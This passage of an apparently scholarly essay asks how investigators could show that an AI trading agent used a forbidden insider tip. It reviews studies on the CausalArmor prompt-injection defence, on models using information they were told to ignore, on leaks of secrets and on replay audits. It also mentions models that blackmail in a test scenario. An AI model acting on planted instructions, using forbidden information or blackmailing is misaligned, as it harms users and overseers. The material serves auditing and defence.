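Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, applied leave-one-out scores to agents' actions in order to stop prompt injection. Before an agent does something with serious consequences, such as sending a message or moving money, the software compares the influence of the user's request with that of each tool result. For a proposed action *Y*, the influence of a piece of context *X* is its leave-one-out score divided by the number of tokens in the action:

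*I*(*X*) = [ log *p*(*Y* | *C*) − log *p*(*Y* | *C* without *X*) ] / |*Y*|

The software flags a tool result *S* if

*I*(*S*) > *I*(user's request) − τ

At the default margin of τ = 0, it flags any tool result that influenced the action more than the user did. It then has another model rewrite the flagged text to remove the planted instructions, hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading that text, and lets the agent choose an action again.

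The probabilities these scores require are often unavailable from commercial models, so Kim and colleagues calculated them with a separate model, Gemma-3-12B, which can process the full context and all the shortened versions in one batch. The table gives results on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used to test Fides. The attack rates are for the benchmark's standard attack, and the last column compares running times without an attack.

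| Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with CausalArmor | Tasks completed without an attack, without and with CausalArmor | Time with CausalArmor (1 = without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5%, 0.6% | 53.6%, 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3%, 0.0% | 89.4%, 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% | 1.22 |

Two of these models resisted the attack fairly well on their own, so a harder test, in which the attacker could read the conversation and adapt, is more informative. In that test, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and running time rose by 38%.

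These are good results for a defence, but they measure the scores and the rewriting together, so they don't show how often a flagged text was the main cause of an action. The software intervenes only after a flag, so the drop of six or seven points for two of the models suggests that it also flagged harmless tool results, although a loss of about six tasks in 97 could be partly due to chance. A mistaken flag does little harm when the only consequence is a rewritten email, but it would do far more if it were used as evidence that a firm had traded on inside information.

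The comparison with the user's request also works less well for tips than for injections. A successful injection makes the agent do something the user never asked for, so the user's request has almost no influence on the action. In the LING case, the manager has demanded profits, which makes any purchase more likely. If the influence scores were 0.8 for the manager's message and 0.5 for Sally's email, CausalArmor would not flag the email, although it could easily be a "significant factor" under *Smith*. CausalArmor's default rule is closer to Andrew Verstein's primary-reason test. It would flag the email if an operator raised the margin to 0.4.

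Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss influence spread over several texts, and suggest testing groups of texts together. They argue that an attacker would find it hard to spread influence this way, because an instruction usually needs one decisive passage. That is plausible for instructions but less so for facts, as the two copies of the merger tip show. Another problem is that the scores come from a separate model, Gemma, so they show what would have influenced Gemma rather than what influenced the agent that traded. The two often agree, since an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of models that differed tenfold in size. But that correlation is calculated across many scores, and any one of them could still be wrong.

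### Finding information and showing its use

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise something from these numbers, such as whether the text is about a merger. If a probe detects the merger in the activations as the agent writes its order, the model has registered Sally's email. In legal terms, this is evidence of awareness but doesn't establish use, because a model that had read the email and decided to ignore it could produce the same reading.

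Activation patching tests whether the information affects the output. In the LING case, it could work as follows:

1. Run the model on the context with Sally's email and store its activations. Record the chance of a purchase, *p*₁.
2. Run it on a version of the same length in which the email reports that the merger has collapsed. Record the chance again, *p*₀.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the activations with those from the first run. Record the new chance, *p*ₓ.
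4. Calculate the share of the effect that the patch restores, (*p*ₓ − *p*₀) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

If the chances are 0.85 and 0.15, and the patch raises the lower one to 0.50, it restores half the effect. That is evidence that the merger news influences the purchase through that part of the model. Lorup's experiment used a related technique that blocks a path inside the model instead of overwriting it.

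The first two steps show whether the decision depends on the news. Patching adds information about how the news affects the decision, which could help distinguish an agent that responds to the merger from one that responds to the warning not to trade. But patching requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. A patch can also put the model into a state that no real text would produce, in which case the output may be poor evidence of normal behaviour.

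### The CHIVE experiments

It would be much simpler if an investigator could read the cause of a decision from the activations without intervening. Karvonen and colleagues, who traced a coding error to two parameter names, built a system called CHIVE that finds such causes automatically, and used the results to test three tools for reading activations. CHIVE has four steps:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
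2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
3. An agent tries roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers keep those that score at least 8 out of 10.

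The researchers then wrote claims that each predicted a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and they dropped the claims in between. The gap is sensible because, with 30 answers before and after an edit, the margin of error can reach 25 points either way.

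For Gemma-3-27B, 1,294 claims remained after further checks. The researchers gave another AI model a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some versions, this predictor could also use one of the three tools up to five times:

- an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
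- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features, each with a short label.

The table gives the chance that a predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
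| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. It also held when the researchers allowed more tool calls and had another AI model spend a night improving the prompts.

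The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of true claims, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked Gemma about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the channel from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting ended the behaviour. The predictor had wrongly concluded that Gemma picked a well-known name, because the lookup tool's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers.

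The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. In a sample of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions stated that one caused the other in only three (0.6%). For the trading agent, such a tool might report "merger" and "purchase of LING", which a supervisor could already see in the log.

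Defenders of these tools often recommend them for suggesting causes that an investigator can then test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two Claude models that predated the publication. In every case, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This is a small sample chosen after the fact, but it gives little reason to think that the tool suggests causes a capable model would miss.

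### What the comparison left out

Karvonen and colleagues did not let predictors use patching or steering (adding to a model's activations to push its output in some direction). They found the correct answer to each claim by editing the prompt and running the model again. A predictor that could change the activations could have run nearly the same experiment, so its score would have shown only that such experiments can find the answer.

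The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that CHIVE provides evidence only against three tools that just read activations, and none against patching. CHIVE also covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can change, and an investigator doesn't need a prediction for such behaviour. The researchers acknowledge this. A full CHIVE investigation cost only about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The researchers see the failure mainly as a bad sign for harder cases, such as determining whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test.

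The tools may do better on memorised events, which are another hard case. They have worked well on models that researchers trained to hide a secret, because the secret shows up in the activations even when nothing in the text mentions it. A memory of Kodak's share price might show up in the same way, but that would again only be evidence that the model had the information, not that it used it.

*Which Differences Matter?* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, October 2026) did include an intervention. A small Qwen model had to apply arithmetic rules to records of three numbers. The researchers recovered information about a rule's values from inside the model and replaced it with activations from another run. The replacements had no stable effect specific to the rule. However, no version of the model met the researchers' standard of competence, and the best answered about 75% of the audit questions correctly,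 so the model may not have been using the rule reliably. Lai and colleagues recommend checking that an intervention can restore a known answer, and that it changes the answer where it should, before drawing conclusions from it.

The researchers got a much clearer result by changing the input, although with a different model. They gave Jev, a commercial decision service, a table containing the values it needed, then altered values so that the table implied a different answer. Jev switched to that answer in 243 of the 282 cases it had previously got right. This twin test required no access to Jev's internals.

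## Whether a model can set aside what it has been told

Lai and colleagues' twin test checked whether Jev used information it was supposed to use. Other researchers have used twin tests to check whether models can ignore information they are not supposed to use. Judge Altimari thought that people who have material information cannot avoid using it. If the same is true of the trading agent, a possession rule would rarely block an innocent trade, but if the agent can ignore Sally's email, the rule would block many trades that the email did not influence.

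### The twin test and net use

In a twin test, researchers write two versions of a situation that differ only in the forbidden fact, then check whether the output changes with it. For *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes this way. In one, a game character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that a mirror is in the warehouse. In the twin, the mechanics name a different object and place. A companion then asks the character what they said. The model that writes the character's reply receives the Spanish text and a list of the languages the character speaks.

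Zhang calls the measure net use:

*D* = share of replies that name their own version's fact − share that name the twin's fact

A reply names a fact if it mentions the object or the place. Net use is the percentage of replies that name their own version's fact minus the percentage that name the twin's. It is 100 percentage points if every reply names its own version's fact and none names the twin's, and zero if the replies don't depend on the fact. The subtraction removes lucky guesses, because a character who always suggests the warehouse will be right in one version and name the twin's fact in the other.

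The same calculation works for the trading agent. Suppose Sally's tip is about LING in one version and about an airline in the other, with these invented results:

| Subject of the tip | Runs with a purchase of LING | Runs with a purchase of the airline |
|---|---|---|
| LING | 75% | 5% |
| Airline | 45% | 35% |

The agent buys the tipped company more often than the other one by 70 points in the LING version, but less often by 10 points in the airline version. Net use is the average of the two differences, 30 points. An investigator who saw only the 75% would overestimate the effect of the tip, because this agent often buys LING anyway.

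Both versions contain the same kind of email, so its length or tone can't explain the difference, though it might in a removal test. But a twin test misses any effect that the two versions share. If a tip made the agent more reluctant to trade regardless of which company it was about, net use would not show it.

### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

Zhang ran the test on 11 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with up to 40 billion parameters. Net use was 66.7 points when the character didn't speak the language and 72.2 points when the scene marked English speech as inaudible to the character. Every model scored above 45 points in both conditions.

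Most of the models could correctly identify the limits they broke. Zhang asked them separately whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, 10 of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and net use in the correctly answered scenes was 68.4 points. Two models often misread the mark for inaudible speech, which explains part of their high rates of using that speech. One character's reply contradicted itself: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

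Clearer wording helped some models. Explicitly stating that the character did not speak the language lowered average net use by 32.7 points, but net use stayed between 39 and 69 points in six models.

The result most relevant to reliance comes from a test in which Zhang had four of the models choose which of two places a character should search. The clue was in speech the character couldn't hear or understand, an action it couldn't see, or a private message to someone else. When the clue pointed to place A instead of place B, the models chose A 49 to 63 percentage points more often, depending on the kind of clue. The effect almost disappeared when Zhang replaced the hidden event with what the character could observe, such as that someone had sent a message.

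Role-play only roughly approximates a trading ban. Fiction often tells readers what the characters have missed, so a model that uses hidden content may just be continuing the story in a familiar way. Zhang suggests this explanation, and one result supports it. Models used almost as much of the hidden content when they wrote the line as the scene's author as when they wrote it as the character. However, these models were also poor at following a direct rule. Adding an explicit rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by only about 20 points.

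### Proprietary models and the layout of the prompt

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested did much better. The table's last column shows net use of inaudible speech in a second prompt format, before and after Zhang gave that format four features of the original: the system prompt, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the wording of the question. All figures are in percentage points.

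| Model | Language the character doesn't speak | Inaudible speech | Inaudible speech in the second format, before and after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0, 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0, 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5, 13.0 |
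| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (large, open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2, 67.2 |

When the character did speak the language, the proprietary models used the content in at least 99% of replies, so they were not just saying less. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate for foreign speech fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points when Zhang let it reason longer, though extra reasoning made little difference for most of the open-weight models.

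For anyone who wants to certify an agent, the study's most worrying result is that a change of format alone could greatly increase a model's use of forbidden information. Gemma-4-31B's net use of inaudible speech rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 9 to 68 points when only the character description changed. Neither change affected what the character could hear. Someone who had tested Gemma only with the layout that scored 0 would have concluded that it respected the limit.

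Zhang tested the proprietary models only on what their characters said, not on where they searched. A model can avoid mentioning a fact and still act on it, so the low rates are better evidence that these models can leave a fact unmentioned than that they can make decisions without using it.

### Deciding as if race and gender were unknown

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested decisions directly. They used 65 scenarios with a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to produce 520 prompts. They also wrote a blind version of each scenario that mentioned neither. The response they recorded was the log odds of a yes:

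log [ *p*(yes) / *p*(no) ]

They then measured how far each response was from the model's response to the blind version. If an instruction to ignore race and gender worked perfectly, the distance would be zero. Instead, every instruction increased it:

| Instruction | Average distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
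| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, with the original still in the context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.8, enough to move a probability from 50% to 79%. But a model that is almost certain may give the same answer after a much larger shift. If its log odds fall from 12 to 8, it will still answer yes practically every time. These distances therefore don't show how many decisions changed.

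The instructions mostly reduced differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted copy, Christian and Mazor found no significant effect of race or gender. The instructions also moved the models' answers further from the blind ones. Part of that movement may have come from the wording of the instructions, which also made Qwen more inclined to say yes on average.

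A lender would probably care more about average differences between groups, but averages can hide unfairness in particular decisions. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men with no special instruction and women when it tried to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

Letting the models consult a blind copy worked better. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer that a fresh copy of itself had given to the blind version. The models usually followed that answer, which brought their responses closer to the blind ones than they had been without any instruction. No significant bias for or against any group remained. This is not evidence that the models could ignore what they had read, because the answer they were given came from a copy that had never read it, an arrangement similar to a bank's information barrier.

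The models also needed help to use the copy. When they could choose whether to consult it, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and they often gave it clues to the information they had been told to ignore. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of its requests to the copy, and Qwen left them in 78%.

A model can also reject its blind copy's answer. Christian and Mazor ran a similar test on 60 disputes in which the user was one of the parties. GPT-4.1 followed the blind copy's answer in 83% of cases when it favored the user and in 76% when it favored the other party. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are both old, and Qwen2.5-7B is also small, so these failures may not occur in current models.

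### Instructions to disregard a score or an outcome

An instruction to disregard something can remove one kind of influence and leave another. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had models grade texts from 0 to 5 after seeing an irrelevant score from an earlier round. Seven of eight models gave lower grades than they did without it. For one summary, they also tried telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score:

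| | Average change in the grade when the earlier score was present | Change in the grade for each extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Warning to disregard it | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, the grade no longer depended on the value of the earlier score, but it still fell when an earlier score was present. A twin test that replaced a 1 with a 3.9 would therefore have shown no influence, although a removal test would have shown the whole drop. The prompt also described the summary as a revision, which may explain the remaining drop. On another task, classifying marketing messages, a wrong earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning but had no effect on average with it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind and concludes that a signal's influence depends on its form and on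 the task.

Newer models have done well on a test of hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome looked beforehand once they know it happened. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely various outcomes were in 90 everyday situations. In separate queries, Jhang told them the outcome and asked them to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. Being told the outcome did not raise the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their estimates were slightly lower than when they had not been told, on average by at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings.

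Overcorrection is also a form of influence, since a model that ignored the outcome would give the same estimate as before. But the shift is small, and Jhang points out that the wording of the question or noise in the original estimates could have caused it.

Knowledge from training seems harder to set aside. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. The models were more accurate on questions settled before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of this gap. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning, about 98% of it contained no reference to later facts, but a gap remained.

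The remaining gap is probably not all due to memory, because Zhang and Stadie found that models often do better on earlier questions even when they can't have memorised the answers. Li and colleagues' best evidence that memory contributes comes from questions settled in late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier. This comparison covers only two models.

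### Customer data after its use is prohibited

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested a case close to that of withdrawn personal data. They gave five models a fictional customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to draft a product offer as a tool call. Most prompts included a memo claiming that the offer had to contain these details. The prompt also restricted their use in 90 sessions, and in 40 of those the model copied at least one detail into the call.

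The models copied data less often under stricter rules. They copied it in 18 of 30 sessions with a general rule to share as little as possible, 14 of 30 with an explicit ban, and 8 of 30 with a ban that explicitly overrode any memo. Under this strictest rule, the Claude models copied data in 8 of 18 sessions, and the two DeepSeek models copied none. Each combination of model, memo and rule had only one run, so these figures are too rough for ranking models.

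Dong and colleagues also tested whether forbidden information could influence an offer without being copied. They set the customer's income to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, told two DeepSeek models not to use it, and checked whether the offer moved to a more expensive product tier. The models chose "standard" in all 60 calls. When the rules allowed them to match the tier to the customer's income, they did so in all 30 calls, so the tier could have revealed the use of income under the ban.

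This is a rare case of models apparently ignoring a forbidden fact in a decision. But the permitted version also included a list of which tier went with which income, and no calls showed the models the income with neither the ban nor that list. "Standard" may have been the default, in which case the models would have chosen it even without the ban.

The experiment also shows how easily ordinary variation can be mistaken for influence. In 58 of 60 pairs of calls with different incomes, the responses differed in some way. But they also differed in all 120 pairs with the same income, mostly in wording. A twin test therefore has to compare the differences between the two versions with the differences between repeated runs of the same version.

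### Traces of a secret in harmless outputs

Forbidding a model to reveal a fact can itself cause the fact to influence what the model writes. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, told eight proprietary models to keep a number secret. The models refused to reveal it when asked directly. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers, and trained another model to guess the secret from the replies.

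The most effective requests recovered every two-digit secret tested from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude and 44% from Gemini. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast revealed nothing detectable about secrets of four or more digits. Every model revealed almost nothing in response to open-ended requests.

Fairoze and colleagues think the traces come from avoidance. They define suppression as

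1 − *P*(secret) / *P*(chance)

where *P*(secret) is how often the model produces the secret among numbers of the same length, and *P*(chance) is how often a random choice would. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 for two-digit secrets, so it produced the secret only about 37% as often as chance. Other numbers in the same context could not be guessed from the replies. More emphatic instructions also made Claude's secrets easier to guess. The share of digits guessed correctly was 5% with a one-line instruction and 64% with a long policy, against 10% for random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the secret almost completely whatever the wording.

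A trading agent that went out of its way to avoid LING after reading Sally's email would behave similarly. Its decisions would depend on the tip, but the agent would not be exploiting it. The avoidance could still be a problem, because an observer might notice it and guess that something was about to happen to LING.

The same researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on routine writing tasks with personal memories in its context. A trained classifier flagged 64% of the cases where a particular memory was present and 32% of those where it was absent. Some replies stated the memory openly, so not all of the influence was hidden, and all the memories belonged to a single fictional user. Still, the result suggests that a model's harmless writing may depend on facts it did not need.

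### Testing a particular agent

For the small open-weight models in Zhang's study, having information is close to using it, so a possession rule would block few innocent decisions. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 kept hidden facts out of their characters' speech almost perfectly, so the rule could be much too broad for them. Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was not drawn towards known outcomes in Jhang's test, but its characters often repeated speech they couldn't understand. None of these experiments gave a recent frontier model a profitable tip, told it not to use the tip, and measured its trades.

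An operator could run that experiment on its own agent:

1. Write pairs of cases in which the forbidden item points to opposite decisions. Keep the prohibition and the rest of the agent's normal prompt in place.
2. Run each version many times, and record the size and direction of each order as well as whether the agent traded.
3. Run the same cases without the item, to catch effects that both versions share.
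4. Run them again with permission to use the item. If the agent still doesn't use it, the item may be of no use for the decision, and the earlier result says little about whether the agent can obey a ban.
5. Repeat the test with different prompt layouts.

The last step needs a large sample of layouts. If 14% of all layouts made the agent use the tip, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). An agent that passes in 20 layouts could therefore still fail in about one layout in seven. It is safer to keep the agent to one layout and repeat the test whenever that layout or the model changes.

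Under the presumption in *Adler*, a firm could offer such results to rebut the inference that its agent used a tip. But the results would show only how the agent usually behaves, so a court would still need evidence about the particular trade.

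## How to remove the information from a long run without changing anything else

To get evidence about a particular trade, an investigator has to go back to the run that led to it. A fair rerun is relatively simple if the agent read a few messages and placed an order. It is much harder if the agent worked through many steps, because the forbidden information may have shaped its notes, searches and plan before it traded.

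Suppose the trading agent's second day went like this:

1. The manager asked for better results.
2. Sally's email about the merger arrived.
3. The agent wrote in its notes file that LING would probably rise this week.
4. It looked up how many LING shares trade each day.
5. It planned to free up cash for a large purchase of LING.
6. It sold its airline shares.
7. It bought 10,000 shares of LING.

If the investigator deletes Sally's email and reruns only step 7, the agent still has the note, the search results, the plan and the cash, so it will probably buy again. The removal test would show almost no effect, even if the agent would not have planned the purchase without the email.

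In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how information survives in this way by planting false statements in conversations with two small models that had long-term memory. An error could persist through the model's memory or through the user's next question, which might take the error for granted. Correcting only the question removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting only the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. Some errors stayed in memory after disappearing from the model's ordinary replies, so an investigator can't assume that the tip is gone because the agent has stopped mentioning it.

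If the investigator rewrites the note and the plan by hand, the edits can hide a real influence, as Macar and colleagues found. In their blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect when inserted into a model's reasoning. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. The models often ignored the handwritten sentences or soon overwrote them. Ideas deleted from one place, especially plans, also tended to reappear later.

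### Restarting before the tip arrives

Replay avoids most of this editing. The investigator restores the agent to an earlier point, makes a change and lets it continue. If the investigator restarts the agent just before step 2 and withholds Sally's email, the agent writes new notes and a new plan without having seen the tip, so there are no copies of it to find.

This measures the tip's total effect, including its effect through the notes and the plan. A restart at step 7, with the tip edited out of everything the agent can see, measures only the tip's remaining direct effect on the order. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that the edited history in a late restart won't match the world if the information has already changed it. Here the agent would find cash in the account and no record of why it had sold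 the airline shares. The total effect is also closer to the question in *Smith*, since a trader who makes a plan because of a tip and then follows the plan has used the tip.

After changing a step in the log, an investigator has to run the agent again from that point rather than assume that the later steps would have stayed the same. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested that assumption by having a different model take over a coding agent's work 30% of the way through. Only 3% to 8% of the later steps in the original recording still described a situation that occurred in the new run.

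Gonuguntla also restarted the runs with the same model and changed nothing. Although the temperature was zero, which should make a model produce the same output each time, between 50% and 96% of these runs departed from the recording at some point. The rate depended on the model and on the software and number format used to run it. A difference between a recorded run and an altered rerun is therefore weak evidence that the alteration caused it.

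### A run as a causal model

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, builds this random variation into the method. Shah writes a run as

τ = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*]

Here *a*ₖ is the agent's action at step *k*, and *o*ₖ is the result that the tool returns. The outcome *y* is a score from 0 to 1, such as 1 for a purchase of LING. An investigator can intervene at any step and then let the agent decide everything after it:

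| Intervention | Example from the LING run |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action without changing anything | The agent reads Sally's email again and chooses again what to do |
| Set the action | The investigator makes the agent skip the note |
| Replace a tool's result | The mail tool returns a message about the car park |
| Edit the history | The investigator deletes the email and the note from the context |
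| Change the model | Another model takes over after the email |

Redrawing provides the baseline for the others. Suppose the investigator restarts the run 40 times with Sally's email in place, and the agent buys LING in 24 of them. With the car park message instead, it buys in 8 of 40. The tip raised the purchase rate by 40 percentage points, from 20% to 60%. Someone who compared the altered runs only with the recorded one, which ended in a purchase, might think the tip accounted for 80 points.

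Redrawing can also show when the agent committed to the purchase. Redrawing step 3 also redraws every later step, so the note could seem important only because the agent got another chance to make a different plan at step 5. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which a redraw changes the outcome by a statistically reliable amount. If redrawing from steps 3, 4 or 5 often prevents the purchase and redrawing from steps 6 or 7 almost never does, the agent committed at step 5, when it made the plan. With few runs, the rule can place this point too early, because small effects at later steps are hard to detect.

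The rule shows when the agent decided, but not why. The plan at step 5 may have come from the tip, the manager's demand or both, so the investigator still has to change what arrived at step 2 to test whether the tip influenced the plan. The rule also shows which restarts come too late, because a deletion after step 5 would change little.

Shah checked the method on artificial runs with known causes. In a three-step run where only the middle step mattered, the method picked that step. Another run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and a version of the method based on Shapley values gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45. The shares of all the steps added up to 0.909, and the true total was 0.91. These tests are good checks of the arithmetic, but they don't show how well the method works on a real agent, because artificial runs have no notes files or half-finished trades.

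### A placebo for every restart

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to compare how well 13 AI models could diagnose failed agent runs. The runs came from agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds. Each diagnosing model read a failed run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. It then did the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score was the difference between the two success rates.

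As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failed runs at random steps and repeated the agent's own action. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, so success after a restart does not by itself show that a change repaired the run. After they subtracted the success rate of a second set of identical restarts, the placebo scored −0.6 points, or about zero. The best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8% and a score of 51.3 points.

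Grok's figures imply that the placebo succeeded only about 4.5% of the time at the steps Grok chose, far less often than at random steps. An investigator therefore needs to run the placebo at the same step as the change. In one case, repeating the agent's own action worked in one of five runs at step 43 and three of five at step 42. A difference that size could easily be chance. Five runs are enough for an average over 62 failures but too few to judge one trade.

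Canale and Soulis could also choose their cases, and they discarded failures that the agent corrected in more than 20% of unchanged restarts. An auditor can't discard a suspicious trade just because the agent might have decided either way, and has to do more runs instead.

### Checking the restored state

A restart is a fair comparison only if it recreates the situation the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should freeze the agent's working state, change only the history and let the agent continue. They also want investigators to measure how closely the restored state matches the original. No such measurement is reported for any of the earlier replay methods they list, including Shah's.

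They showed why it matters with an experiment that involved no AI model. A program followed a fixed procedure in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved its state at 24 points, restored each one five times and compared what happened next with the original run:

| Method of restoring the state | Differed from the original, 5% tool failures | Differed from the original, 20% tool failures |
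|---|---|---|
| Saved copy, identical to the byte | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Saved copy plus position in the random numbers | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Recorded steps carried out again from the start | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved copies did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every restored copy started the sequence again. Comparing the five copies with each other would not have revealed the error, because they always agreed even when they differed from the original.

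In this experiment, the final result was the same every time because the program kept trying until the tools worked. An investigator who compares purchase rates over many runs doesn't need identical random numbers in both versions, only numbers from the same distribution. Systematic errors are more serious. If a restored price tool returns today's price of LING instead of the price on the day of the trade, every run will be wrong in the same direction. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replay to train coding agents, notes that averaging more runs cannot generally remove such an error.

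In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that the measured quality of a restoration also depends on what the investigator compares. They replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced all the printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were in printed text about when a login would expire, so ignoring the printed output raised the figures to 66 with the original settings and 70 with the reset.

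That text would probably not affect a purchase of LING, but an agent reads whatever its tools print, so an investigator should not be quick to dismiss such differences. Even a perfect match may not be enough. In one case, two restorations passed every check, yet the same password-reset request then produced different codes in the database because the random number generators were in different states, which none of the checks covered.

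### Deletion, filler, twins and rewritten text

Once the investigator has restored the run, there are several ways to alter Sally's email:

| Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the email | Would the agent have acted this way if nothing had arrived? |
| Replace it with neutral text of the same length | Did the content matter, apart from the arrival of a message? |
| Replace it with a false twin, such as news that the merger has collapsed | Does the decision follow the particular fact? |
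| Give the same news a permitted source, such as a newspaper | Does the agent treat the news differently when it may use it? |
| Keep the facts but rewrite the wording | Did the message push the agent beyond what its facts supported? |

Deleting the message comes closest to the question in the British defence, which is whether the decision would have been the same without the information. But deletion also shortens the context and removes the arrival of a message, which might prompt the agent to start a new round of searches whatever the message says. If neutral text replaces the message instead, the agent still receives a message. The replacement should be something a colleague might plausibly send, or the agent may react to how odd it is.

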